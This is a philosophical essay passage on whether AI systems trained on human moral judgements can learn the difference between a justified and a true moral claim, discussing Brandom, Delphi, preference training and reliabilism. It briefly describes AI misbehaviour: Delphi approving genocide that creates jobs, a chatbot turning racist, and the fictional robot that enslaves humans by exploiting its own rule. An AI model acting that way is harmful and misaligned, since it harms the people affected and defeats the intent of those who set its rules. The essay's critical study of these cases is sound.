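- I am entitled to say that this act is cruel.

Whenever I am justified in saying "The act is cruel," I also seem justified in saying "I am entitled to say that the act is cruel." If a sentence's meaning were just the conditions under which people may use it, these two sentences would be hard to tell apart. Brandom distinguishes them by what each rules out.

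He tests the swatch case by imagining a world in which rational beings never evolved. Things could be red there, but nobody could be entitled to say so. *Vocabularies of Pragmatism*, Brandom's essay on Rorty, defends the idea that something can be true when nobody is around to state it. There were photons before there were people, so it was already true that there were photons. What someone claims can be true without a speaker, even though the act of claiming needs one.

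Cruelty is a slightly awkward case, because a cruel act needs somebody to commit it. But an ape could torment an injured rival in a world where no creature ever learned to speak, and many people would call that cruel. If so, an act can be cruel in a world without speakers, even though I could not be entitled to say so in that world. Readers who think that only speakers can be cruel can instead imagine a man beating a dog in an empty wood, in a world where I was never born. The beating would be just as cruel, although I would not be entitled to say anything about it.

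Someone can also be entitled to call an act cruel when it isn't. Suppose I look into a ship's cabin and see a man sawing at the leg of a screaming sailor. I have good reason to call this cruel, but the man is a surgeon removing a gangrenous leg. So it isn't always safe to accept "if I am entitled to call this act cruel, then it is cruel", though it is always safe to accept "if this act is cruel, then it is cruel". Anyone who has mastered both sentences knows this, and so distinguishes truth from justification, even if she has never heard either word.

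Brandom thinks that every community whose members give and ask for reasons has what it needs to draw this distinction. If so, taking part in this practice is sufficient for having the concept of error, but premise 2 is that it is necessary. Supporting premise 2 requires the further claim that only those who give and ask for reasons make claims or use concepts. Brandom believes this further claim, but in this chapter he treats it as a hypothesis and explores its consequences.

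Hale and Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, doubt that commitment and entitlement can explain the difference between "it is cruel" and "I am entitled to call it cruel". The claim "nobody knows anything about this act" is compatible with the act's being cruel, but not with my being entitled to call it cruel. By Brandom's definition, someone who commits herself to this claim should therefore keep her entitlement to the first sentence and lose her entitlement to the second. But she cannot do this if a speaker is entitled to either sentence exactly when she is entitled to the other. Brandom's definition then makes the claim incompatible with both sentences, and the difference between them disappears.

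Brandom replies, in a note that credits Wright with the point, that the two entitlements may coincide at first sight but differ once a speaker has given up any entitlements that clash with her other commitments. Hale and Wright argue that if the entitlements can differ for any reason, that difference is enough to distinguish the two sentences, and Brandom's apparatus is unnecessary.

Both sides accept that the sentences differ in meaning and that competent speakers treat them differently. They disagree about whether the rules of the game explain the difference or whether we must know what the sentences mean before we can state the rules. If Hale and Wright are correct, Brandom has given a good test for the concept of moral error but has not shown that the concept comes from taking part in the game.

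### Can a whole community be wrong?

The surgeon in the cabin misleads one observer, but the judge's port is a harder case because nearly everyone whose opinion counts there agrees. Brandom says that his result holds even if being entitled to a claim is only a status that members of a community give one another. Hale and Wright's example helps to show why: "all ravens are black" is a different claim from "we have evidence that all ravens are black and no significant evidence against it". If an unnoticed grey raven is nesting in the Cairngorms, the first claim is false even though the second is true. A whole community can therefore be wrong about ravens, and can understand that it might be.

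The judge and his friends already know what a flogging does to a man's back. If they deny that it is cruel, they are not making the mistake of the observer at the cabin, which someone may eventually correct by seeing the grey raven. They may be misapplying their own word. They would call it cruel to inflict the same pain on a horse for the same reason, so by their own standard the flogging is cruel. But suppose the port's speakers had always used "cruel" so that nothing done to a slave could count. The difference in form between "this is cruel" and "we are entitled to call this cruel" would remain, but it would not help anyone in the port find a mistake. Reinikainen raises a related worry about Brandom's main book, questioning whether objectivity as a "structural feature" of how speakers keep track of one another's commitments is enough to support Brandom's claims.

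Brandom's account of knowledge in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* makes it clearer who could find the mistake. When we say that someone knows something, we attribute to her a commitment to a claim and an entitlement to that commitment, and we endorse the claim ourselves. Only the endorsement concerns truth. Someone who calls the people of the port justified but wrong grants them the entitlement but withholds the endorsement. A historian can do this, and so could Cugoano. A man who agrees with the people of the port about everything cannot do it for any particular belief, since he would have to reject something he believes. He can only admit that some of their shared beliefs are probably false.

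Hale and Wright explain communal error differently. They suggest that an account like Brandom's could treat a claim as true if it is "superassertible", meaning that some justification for it would survive any amount of scrutiny and new information. The port's justification for denying that slavery is cruel would presumably not survive a careful reading of Cugoano. In unpublished notes that they quote, Brandom objected that new information can include false beliefs, which might overturn a good justification. He added that we cannot exclude false beliefs without already using the idea of truth. Hale and Wright reply that the new beliefs need only be justified, and that false beliefs become harder to justify as justified ones accumulate. This is plausible for claims about ravens, but less plausible for a port that gets all its new information about slavery from slave owners.

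### Concepts with a purpose

It matters, then, how a community came to have a word like "cruel" and what it uses the word for. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that modern people no longer fully understand the moral words they inherit, because the ways of life those words came from have broken up. His contemporary Julius Kovesi also thought that moral concepts belong to social life, but was more interested in how they work. *MacIntyre and Kovesi on the Nature of Moral Concepts* (Ewin and Tapper, 2012) compares the two.

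Kovesi distinguished the material elements of a concept from its formal element, or point, which is the reason people have for wanting the concept. People commit murder by shooting their victims, starving them or stabbing them with icicles, and no list of methods will ever be complete, because killing someone by a new method can still be murder. These methods belong under one concept because people want to pick out unjust killings. Someone who had memorised every murder conviction without understanding that reason would not know how to judge the next case.

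The same approach helps with lies. MacIntyre discusses a Dutch woman who told a Nazi official that her Jewish neighbour's child was her own. He looks for a rule that permits her lie, and settles on one that requires truthfulness in all relationships but allows lying to aggressors who threaten those relationships, if lying is the least harmful effective defence. Kovesi instead invents a concept, "savingdeceit", for deceiving someone in order to save an innocent life. Pushing a wardrobe in front of the door to the victim's hiding place is also savingdeceit, although nobody has said anything false. Ewin and Tapper prefer Kovesi's approach because MacIntyre's rule, like any other, needs interpreting.

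If concepts have a point, a community can apply its own concepts wrongly. A Virginia law of 1669 declared that a master who killed a resisting slave while punishing him had committed no felony. The legislators still applied the idea of an unjust killing in other cases, but they had an interest in not applying it here. Ewin and Tapper also think this limits relativism. Societies interpret justice differently, but their views have to share a point to count as views about justice. Without a shared point, they could not recognise that they disagreed.

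But "savingdeceit" is also a problem for premise 2. No community had ever used the word, yet Kovesi explained it in a paragraph and his readers could immediately apply it to cases involving wardrobes and disguises. This shows that people can master a moral concept that has no history of its own. It doesn't show that someone could learn their first moral concept from a description, because Kovesi's readers already had the concepts of innocence and injustice.

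### Could an outsider use the word "cruel"?

"Cruel" is a thick concept, because it both describes and evaluates. When we call an act cruel, we condemn it and say something about the suffering involved, whereas when we call it wrong, we condemn it without saying much about what happened. Some philosophers think we can split a thick concept into a description and an attitude. If so, an outsider who had no idea why anyone minds suffering could learn the descriptive half and use the word correctly.

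In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell doubted that an outsider could learn to apply a moral concept without understanding its point. The acts people call cruel, for example, may have nothing in common that he could see without some understanding of why cruelty matters. They include shunning a child but not a nurse's treatment of a patient, even when the patient is in more pain. The outsider could learn a list of past verdicts but might still get the next new case wrong, as Wittgenstein's pupil, who was taught to add 2, went wrong after 1000.

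Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that everyone learns such words from a limited number of examples. People then largely agree about new cases, which would be hard to explain if the facts contained no pattern for them to pick up. If there is a pattern, an outsider might pick it up too, even if it is too complicated to state. McDowell can answer that only people with certain concerns can see it. That may be true, but it is partly an empirical claim about who can learn the pattern.

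His own claim is also weaker than premise 2. He thought only that an outsider must try to make sense of a community's attitudes, not that the outsider must share them. Slave owners, for example, used "insolent" for any sign that a slave thought himself their equal. A historian who despises this concept can still work out which gestures they would have called insolent, including some that no owner ever recorded. She understands the concept's point without having taken part in the practice.

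### Three readings of premise 2

Premise 2 could require any of three things:

- Moral concepts arose historically, among people who argued with one another.
- Each person who has these concepts must have grown up taking part in such arguments.
- Each person must also go on taking part, or lose the concepts.

The historical claim is almost certainly true, but it doesn't imply that any agent is unable to grasp moral concepts. A student can master algebra, for example, without having taken part in its history.

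A person can keep a moral concept without continuing to take part in the shared practice. A castaway does not forget what cruelty is when he loses contact with other people. After fifty years he might not know how people at home use the word, but he would still have the concept. Continued participation matters more for making claims than for understanding them. Brandom (2018) describes a claim as a commitment whose entitlement is always potentially at issue, which seems to require someone who can challenge it. Whether a machine can answer for its claims is therefore a separate question from whether it understands moral concepts.

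The argument against machine moral knowledge needs the claim about upbringing, which Davidson's best-known thought experiment tests. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and destroys him, while by coincidence a dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, because he never learned the words in situations that could give them meaning.

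Suppose the lightning had copied Woolman instead. Swamp-Woolman would tell the judge that slavery is cruel, listen to his answers and reconsider his own view if he heard a good objection. It is hard to say what he lacks. Davidson's verdict is more convincing for names, since Swamp-Woolman never met Woolman's mother and so cannot remember her. But knowing what cruelty is does not require having encountered any one particular cruel act. And even if Davidson is right that Swamp-Woolman would lack the concept at first, a year of conversation would give him the history he needs, without a childhood.

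A trained system also differs from Swampman because its dispositions to use human words come from people's actual use of those words, not from coincidence. Anyone who thinks that it has no moral concepts has to explain what is wrong with this history, rather than claim that it has no history.

One reason to doubt that an artificial agent can be responsible for its actions is that people designed it. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. He grows up normally and does what she planned. Philosophers who think responsibility depends on history may say he is not responsible, whereas Harry Frankfurt thought it depends on whether a person now endorses his own desires, however he acquired them. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because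 they are not autonomous, although some kinds of design might be exceptions. He thinks letting artificial agents evolve is more promising.

This debate is about whether an agent's actions are its own, not about which concepts it has. Mele's man presumably understands cruelty as well as his neighbours do, since he grew up among them. Gudmunsen also thinks an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons without being responsible. He wants artificial moral agents because they would be outsiders. He says that trying to correct humanity's shared biases by consulting more humans is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". But if premise 2 is right, an agent completely outside human practice could not help correct those biases, because it would not understand what they were about.

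The claim about upbringing therefore seems too strong as well, though a weaker version is plausible. To have the concept of moral error, an agent probably needs a history in which something other than its own opinion could count against its judgements. For humans, parents and playmates provide most of this outside check, but none of the four arguments rules out other sources.

### Do language models favour inferentialism?

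Inferentialism is Brandom's view that the meaning of a sentence lies in what supports it and what follows from it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that it suits language models better than theories on which words get their meaning by representing the world. A model learns to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple" without anyone programming in a rule of logic. A model that has only text cannot look at a pig, so it connects "it" to "that pig" by relating words to earlier words. In their view, the people who rate the model's answers play the part of a community that punishes incorrect moves.

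They conclude that truth for a chatbot is a kind of consensus established through its exchanges with people. They point out that a model would probably come to "believe" that apples are rainbow-coloured if its training data consistently said so, and would probably give unethical answers if raters consistently marked ethical ones down. On this view, if the judge's friends did the rating, "slavery is permissible" would be true for the model, and not just justified. The raters could not be wrong under such a theory. It also fits badly with Brandom's argument about the swatch, which was meant to show that the content of a claim goes beyond anyone's attitude to it.

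Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge that a model trained only on text matches an extreme version of inferentialism, which leaves out perception and which Brandom considers plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts. "Cruel" is not one of those, because people apply it to what they see and hear. Models that also process images may come closer to Brandom's own version. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether a model uses concepts in Brandom's sense. They also note that Jaroslav Peregrin's attempt to explain the norms of language biologically is hard to extend to models, because models have no evolutionary history.

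Still, Brandom's parrot fails to make a claim because it doesn't know what follows from "the swatch is red". If a model drew every inference that competent speakers draw with "cruel", and did not infer that an act is cruel merely from the fact that someone is entitled to call it cruel, it might still fail to make a claim, but for a different reason.

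## Can the difference be learned from records of human judgement?

Whether a system could learn to draw the inferences that competent speakers draw with "cruel" depends on its training data and what its training rewards. Premise 3 is that training supplies only a record of people's moral arguments. The first half of premise 4 is that a system cannot learn from such a record how a justified claim differs from a true one. One reason to believe both is that the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, contains no term for truth.

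### What prediction rewards

Let x be a description of an act and y an annotator's verdict on it. The model gives each possible verdict a probability, written p(y given x), and training adjusts the model to minimise the loss, which is the average of −log p(y given x) over all the examples. An example adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave the annotator's verdict a high probability, and adds more and more as that probability approaches zero.

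Suppose 100 annotators judge an act, and 85 call it acceptable while 15 call it wrong. If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.85 log q − 0.15 log (1 − q).

This is lowest when 0.85/q equals 0.15/(1 − q), which means that q is 0.85. Some other values, using natural logarithms, are much worse:

| Probability the model gives to "acceptable" | Average loss |
|---|---|
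| 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 3.92 |

These figures don't depend on whether the act is acceptable. If the act is wrong, a model that is 99% confident it is wrong has judged it correctly, but its loss is about nine times that of a model that matches the crowd. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, conclude that even a good model of this kind would at best give the results of a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. A system that reports only its most likely verdict gives even less information than a poll, because it answers "acceptable" every time and leaves out the 15 dissenters.

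### What raters approve of

Developers usually go on to train chatbots on people's ratings. In one common method, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers then build a second model that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for changing its earlier behaviour too much.

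If 85 of 100 raters prefer the answer "acceptable" to the answer "wrong", its score is higher by log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The chatbot now gains nothing by reproducing the 85–15 split. If the penalty is small, it does best by giving the preferred answer nearly every time. Training on ratings therefore changes the target from what people say to what raters approve of, and can make a majority view look unanimous.

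The training objective still has no term for truth. Developers can tell raters to reward true answers, but even conscientious raters can only reward answers that seem true to them.

Ratings make premise 3 slightly inaccurate, because a rater responds to something the system produced, whereas old letters and law books were written without reference to its output. But this method gives the system only a score, not a reasoned objection. A child whose parents answered each of her moral opinions with only a thumbs up or a thumbs down would learn what they approved of, but she would have to guess why.

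### Delphi and its critics

Wallach considered the program Delphi the first serious attempt at machine moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers about everyday situations, such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn late at night. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column. On new examples Delphi was correct 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model of the period, scored 60.2% with no examples to imitate and 82.8% with thirty. Delphi's score fell to 80.4% when it had to classify acts as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion.

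"Correct" here means that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers had shared the views of the judge's dinner guests, Delphi would have been marked correct for calling slavery permissible. Agreement is also a poor guide when people are torn. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions stealing money to feed one's hungry children, and asks what the correct response from a moral machine would be.

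Some of Delphi's mistakes clearly didn't come from the crowdworkers. It called genocide "wrong" but "okay" if it creates jobs, and it rated torturing a cat as acceptable "if others don't see it". It called practising the drums fine at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Hardly any crowdworker would approve of genocide because it creates jobs, so a better predictor of crowdworkers would make fewer mistakes of this kind, and the mistakes are little evidence for or against premise 4.

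A better predictor of human judgement would reproduce human prejudice more faithfully. Brown Political Review's *Artificial Ethics* reports that the first public version of Delphi ranked being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the sentences, and with 6.1% of those about social class and wealth. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%.

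So Delphi had learned to treat claims about how the world is differently from claims about how it should be, but this is not yet the difference between truth and justification. A version of Delphi trained on the port's verdicts could learn to say that runaway slaves often escape and that they shouldn't. It would distinguish the facts from the port's ideals without having learned that those ideals might be wrong.

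Talat and colleagues object that systems like Delphi treat the average opinion as morally correct, even though most people in some parts of Europe hold discriminatory views about Roma. The researchers think that ethics develops through debate and dissent, which a model's verdict doesn't allow for, and they call the result "populism without democracy". They also reject the developers' claim that Delphi only describes what people think, because outputting "it's wrong" is prescriptive.

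Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. But a survey gives the percentage of respondents who consider something wrong, whereas Delphi's "it's wrong" has the form of a moral judgement. The comparison would hold if every Delphi answer began "most crowdworkers would say that", which would make Delphi resemble Frank and Klincewicz's weather forecast.

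Their other defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start by looking for patterns in many people's judgements. A moral realist might hope that these judgements converge on the truth, just as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar is often close to the real number. An antirealist can treat the judgements as the material from which people construct a morality. Jiang and colleagues do not choose between these views. Talat and colleagues object that a model built from conflicting judgements would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgements and aims to reconcile them. This fairly defends the method, but they admit that Delphi does not reconcile judgements in the way the method requires.

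Delphi's researchers agree with their critics that crowds share prejudices, and think that principles of justice have to correct what a machine learns from examples. In testing Delphi, they therefore assumed that everyone has all the rights in the Universal Declaration, and they acknowledge that this excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. That decision is hard to object to, but it was the researchers who applied a standard by which the crowd could be wrong. Delphi's training objective contained no such standard. Further training on 78,131 questions from users of the public demo, many about race, gender and other identities, reduced the failure rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. Crowdworkers still supplied the answers to these questions, but the researchers had chosen the questions with the bias in mind.

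Talat and colleagues complained that the original paper represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists. The revised journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), was co-written by the philosopher Regina Rini. It notes at the start that millions of people already use AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions. The developers had warned the public not to take moral advice from Delphi, but a warning on one research demo does little for people who already ask chatbots what to do.

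### Arvan's dilemma

If learning from the crowd reproduces the crowd's mistakes, programmers might instead write the moral concepts into the machine themselves. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that this fails too, and that programmers face a trilemma.

If designers gave moral words strict definitions, the machine would apply its rules even in cases where almost everyone would make an exception. A machine with a strict rule against lying, for example, would tell a murderer where his intended victim was hiding. Adding exceptions does not solve the problem, because people disagree about what the exceptions are.

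Programmers could instead let the machine interpret the words for itself, but it might then find the kind of loophole that worried Badea and Artus. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm concludes that it should enslave them for their own protection. People exploit the same freedom, as when someone watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he didn't kill anyone. Nobody knows how much freedom the machine should have.

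A machine that learned what moral words mean from human behaviour would learn from our vices as well. Arvan's example is a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce racist and genocidal remarks within a day of its release. A learning system needs what he calls the "right target", which actual human behaviour does not provide.

Arvan also explains why a high rate of agreement proves little. GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, matched the answers of five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. He objects that even 99% would be unacceptable if the other 1% included enslaving humanity. Delphi's 92.8% is open to the same objection, since the score gives approving of genocide the same weight as a mistake about lawnmowers.

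He proposes giving machines the ability and the motive to imagine different pasts and futures from several people's perspectives. They would aim to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community has publicly negotiated. This is a better target than behaviour, because people usually negotiate higher standards than they live up to. But the judge and his friends had also negotiated what counts as cruel, without consulting the people they enslaved. A machine in the port would need some reason to check whose views had been left out.

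### Would the same argument rule out chemistry?

The argument from the training objective seems to prove too much, because it applies equally to factual text. If 85 of 100 writers repeat a myth about the brain, the best prediction is an 85% chance that the next writer will repeat it too. By the same reasoning, a language model could not learn the difference between truth and popularity in any subject. Krzanowski and Lipińska, who deny that language models know anything, might welcome this conclusion. But models answer many factual questions correctly, including questions about popular myths, although truth is not part of the prediction objective. Anyone who makes the argument only about morality has to explain why morality is different.

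When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the real weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality in the same way, because an ox has one weight that anyone with a scale can verify, while moral claims can't be checked independently.

However, the average guess was close to the ox's weight before anyone weighed the ox, and weighing it only let people find this out. If there are moral truths, average moral opinion could likewise be close to them, even though we have no moral scale and so no simple way to check.

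Checking matters more for how it changes the record over time. Physicians recommended bleeding for centuries, then some of them counted deaths, and later textbooks gave different advice. A model trained on the later textbooks benefits from that count without having to repeat it. For some subjects, developers can also build checks into training. In mathematics, they can reward a model when a separate program confirms its answer, but no program can confirm a moral judgement, such as that a flogging is cruel.

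People do correct some errors in moral texts. Many defences of slavery relied on factual claims, such as that enslaved people were content, and their escapes and petitions contradicted these claims. On Habermas's and Lafont's views, objections from the people affected are among the best evidence of whether a norm is right. But this correction is slow, and the people who could supply it are often the least able to publish. Morality therefore does seem to differ from chemistry in how well people have been able to correct the record, though prediction works the same way in both.

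### Learning from dissent

The record also contains people disagreeing, changing their minds and admitting that they were wrong. Talat and colleagues criticise the averaging of opinions by quoting John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem so absurd in the next that people struggle to imagine how anyone believed it. But Mill's sentence is itself part of the record, so a model trained on it has an example of the distinction it is said to be unable to learn.

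A model also needs the distinction to predict well. The best value of p(y given x) depends on everything in x, including who is writing and what came before. The model has to predict different verdicts from a planter and from Cugoano. It also has to predict different continuations for "everyone believed that slavery was permissible" and "slavery was permissible", because writers often follow the first with "but". Novels, memoirs and court judgments contain many stories like the one about the surgeon in the ship's cabin. A model that treated "she was entitled to think so" and "it was so" as the same claim would predict these stories badly.

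A defender of premise 4 can reply that the model only learns how people talk about moral error. When it wrongly predicts a sentence of Cugoano's, training corrects it about what Cugoano wrote, not about slavery. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that successful prediction amounts to moral knowledge. But premise 4 is about the concept of moral error, which requires some idea of what would count against a claim. The record describes what has counted against moral claims, such as evidence from slave ships, the testimony of victims and the discovery that a principle had been applied to some people and not others. The judge learned much of what he knew about Roman errors from books, and that is no reason to deny that he has the concept. He had other experience to help him understand the books, so his case does not prove that text is enough. Still, the first half of premise 4 needs more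 support than the fact that the training objective does not include truth. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models have learned the concept.

The choice of training records affects what a system can learn about the difference. One of Delphi's sources deliberately left out divisive cases such as mercy killing, and most of its training examples paired a short description with a verdict and no argument. Delphi's training data therefore lacked much of what could have taught it that a popular verdict may be mistaken, so Premise 4 is more plausible for Delphi than for a model trained on whole libraries of books.

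### Eleven judges

The marbles argument has a counterpart for verdicts, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that eleven judges each answer yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least six judges are right. The chance that exactly k of them are right is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven, multiplied by 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k). Adding up the results for k from 6 to 11 gives

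0.132 + 0.220 + 0.257 + 0.200 + 0.093 + 0.020 = 0.922.

The majority is right about 92% of the time, although no single judge does better than 70%. With 101 such judges it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A system that learned the majority verdict could therefore be much more reliable than any single judge.

Now suppose that the judges all went to the same schools and own the same kind of property. On one question in five, a shared prejudice leads them all to the wrong answer. On the other questions, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 is 0.7. But the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, and adding more judges with the same prejudice can't raise that figure above 80%. If the judges shared every bias, so that they always erred together, the majority would do no better than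 a single judge.

Agreement can also be misleading. These judges are unanimous whenever the prejudice affects their answers, but on the other questions all eleven are right only about 23% of the time. Slightly more than half of their unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong, while the majority is almost always right when they disagree. A learner that treated agreement as a sign of truth would be most confident about the questions on which it had learned a prejudice. These numbers are invented. Unanimity among real people is not usually a bad sign, because they also agree about easy questions, such as whether to convict a man on forged evidence, but a learner cannot tell an easy question from a shared prejudice by counting votes.

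The human judgements used to train Delphi were probably not very independent of one another. Talat and colleagues report that the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American in the source datasets that describe them.

### Which errors could a learner filter out?

In a large enough sample, averaging tends to cancel out mistakes that people make independently, such as when one annotator condemns a harmless act out of spite and another misreads the question.

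A learner could also find errors that conflict with the same people's other beliefs. Software could list conflicting judgements, such as the port's verdicts on flogging a horse and flogging a man. But it would still need a reason to reject one verdict rather than the other, because the port could also become consistent by approving of both floggings. Moral errors that depend on factual ones are easier to deal with when the record also contains the facts. For example, records of slaves escaping are evidence against the claim that they were contented.

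Errors that most people make and a minority disputes are harder to filter out. A system that predicts the typical verdict will repeat them. But a system that has learned from the whole record also has the minority's arguments, and information about who profited from the disputed practice and who suffered from it. It might detect that past societies often came to regret practices that the beneficiaries defended and the victims condemned. It could then identify slavery as doubtful even from the writings of 1770. Training it only to predict verdicts would not reward it for acting on that doubt, and whether any existing method could make it do so is a separate question.

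A learner could not filter out an error if everyone in the record shares it, it fits their other beliefs, it depends on no factual mistake that the record corrects, and it harms only people who left no objection. No one can give a current example in print, because calling it an error would add a dissenting voice to the record. A person who had learned only from the same sources could not filter out the error either, until she met somebody the sources had left out, as the judge could have done by walking down to the harbour.

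## Could a machine know a moral truth by being reliable or by understanding it?

Suppose engineers found records good enough to train a system whose moral verdicts were nearly always true. Its verdict for the judge would be that slavery is wrong, and it might be right about practices that hardly anyone has questioned yet. According to premise 1, the system would still lack moral knowledge unless it grasped that a justified moral claim may be false. That requirement looks too strict, because people seem to know a great deal before they have any idea of justification.

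### What a child knows

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The psychologists asked where Maxi would look for it when he came back, and the three-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where the chocolate was now. Maxi has good reason to think the chocolate is where he left it, so his belief is justified but false. The three-year-olds failed to recognise this belief, even though they knew where the chocolate was.

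Knowledge in general therefore doesn't seem to require a grasp of the difference between truth and justification. Davidson would disagree, since he thought nobody can believe anything without knowing that beliefs can be wrong. But on his view, a three-year-old who walks straight to the cupboard with the chocolate might have no beliefs about it, which is hard to accept.

Reliability may not be enough for moral knowledge. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent needs moral concepts but need not have any experiences. In her view, toddlers can act but are not moral agents because they lack these concepts. She thinks that having them plausibly involves at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. A girl with this ability will say that hitting her brother would be wrong even if her teacher allowed it. If she thought hitting was wrong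 only because adults forbid it, we might say that she knew the rule but did not yet know that hitting was wrong.

This supports a weaker version of premise 1, that knowing an act is wrong requires understanding that someone's permission would not make it right. The girl can meet this condition without suspecting that a careful argument accepted by everyone she trusts might also lead her to a false moral conclusion.

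A machine might meet it too. Semler's account of concepts is functional, so having a concept depends on what an agent can do with it, although she does not claim that existing systems have any concepts. She suggests that a thinker may need to be able to recombine her concepts, so that if she can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, she can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. By the same standard, a system that can represent masters as having rights and slaves as having duties should be able to represent slaves as having rights and masters as having duties. The judge could also do this, though he would call the result absurd.

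### Knowing by being reliable

Reliabilism explains why the three-year-olds knew where the chocolate was. On a simple version of the view, an agent knows something if her belief is true and comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Eyesight and memory are such processes. A child doesn't have to know that they are reliable, or even that she is using them.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, extend this approach to AI. They cite Alvin Goldman, who set out a reliabilist theory of justification in 1979, and hold that AI systems can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as they reliably track it. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny these systems have justified beliefs, but think the effects on people matter more for ethics and safety. Their subject is knowledge in general, but a reliabilist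 could say the same about ethics. If a system's verdicts came from a process that usually identifies cruelty correctly, and if those verdicts counted as beliefs, the system would know that a flogging is cruel, and Premise 1 would be false.

However, it is often unclear which process a reliabilist should assess. When the woman in the first section followed her friend's advice, she was relying on a person of excellent moral judgement, but she was also relying on a coin toss. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first describes a reliable process. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

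Whether a moral machine counts as reliable depends on how broadly we describe the questions it answers, and this is a serious problem. A system might be right about 95% of all moral questions but wrong about nearly every question on which the writers of its training data shared a prejudice. Its process is reliable if we describe it as answering moral questions, but unreliable if we describe it as answering questions about people those writers despised. The narrower description seems better when someone asks about those people, because she can use it to judge how far to trust the answer. A reliabilist should therefore decide subject by subject whether a machine has moral knowledge.

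### Checking a thermometer and checking a judge

Anyone who doubts a thermometer can put it in melting ice or compare it with other thermometers. A moral judge is harder to check because we would need moral truths that we had obtained without relying on the judge. This difficulty, called the calibration problem, also applies to the moral microscope.

The usual substitute is to compare a machine with people. Suppose a panel answers a set of yes-or-no moral questions, each of which has a right answer. The panel is right about a fraction r of them, and the machine agrees with the panel on a fraction a. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If a and r add up to at least 1, the fraction m that the machine gets right must satisfy

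a + r − 1 ≤ m ≤ 1 − |a − r|.

The machine is right least often if it departs from the panel only where the panel is right, and most often if its departures correct as many of the panel's mistakes as possible. If the two agree 93% of the time and the panel is right 90% of the time, the machine is right between 83% and 97% of the time. With the same agreement and a panel that is right only 60% of the time, the range is 53% to 67%. So we can judge how reliable the machine is from its rate of agreement only if we already know how reliable the panel is.

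Human judges face the same problem. We could check the panel against a better panel, but eventually we would have to rely on moral judgements that we had not checked independently.

Physicists once had a similar problem with thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They could not check their thermometers against the real temperature because they had no other way to measure it precisely. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress without knowing any true temperatures by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how he made them. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he trusted them more.

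Moral philosophers could borrow this method by comparing the verdicts of people from very different backgrounds, or of systems trained on records from different societies, and distrusting any verdict that varied with the background. The judge's view of slavery would fail this test, since he probably would not have held it if he had been born a slave. But passing the test would not prove much, because different sources can share the same error. Most surviving Greek, Roman and biblical writers accepted slavery, so systems trained separately on their works would probably have agreed that it was permissible.

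None of this refutes reliabilism, which requires a process to be reliable but does not require anyone to have checked it. A thermometer sealed in a cave may be accurate even if nobody reads it. Likewise, a machine could have moral knowledge even if we could not distinguish it from one that merely agreed with us. The calibration problem would, however, leave us little basis for crediting the machine with that knowledge.

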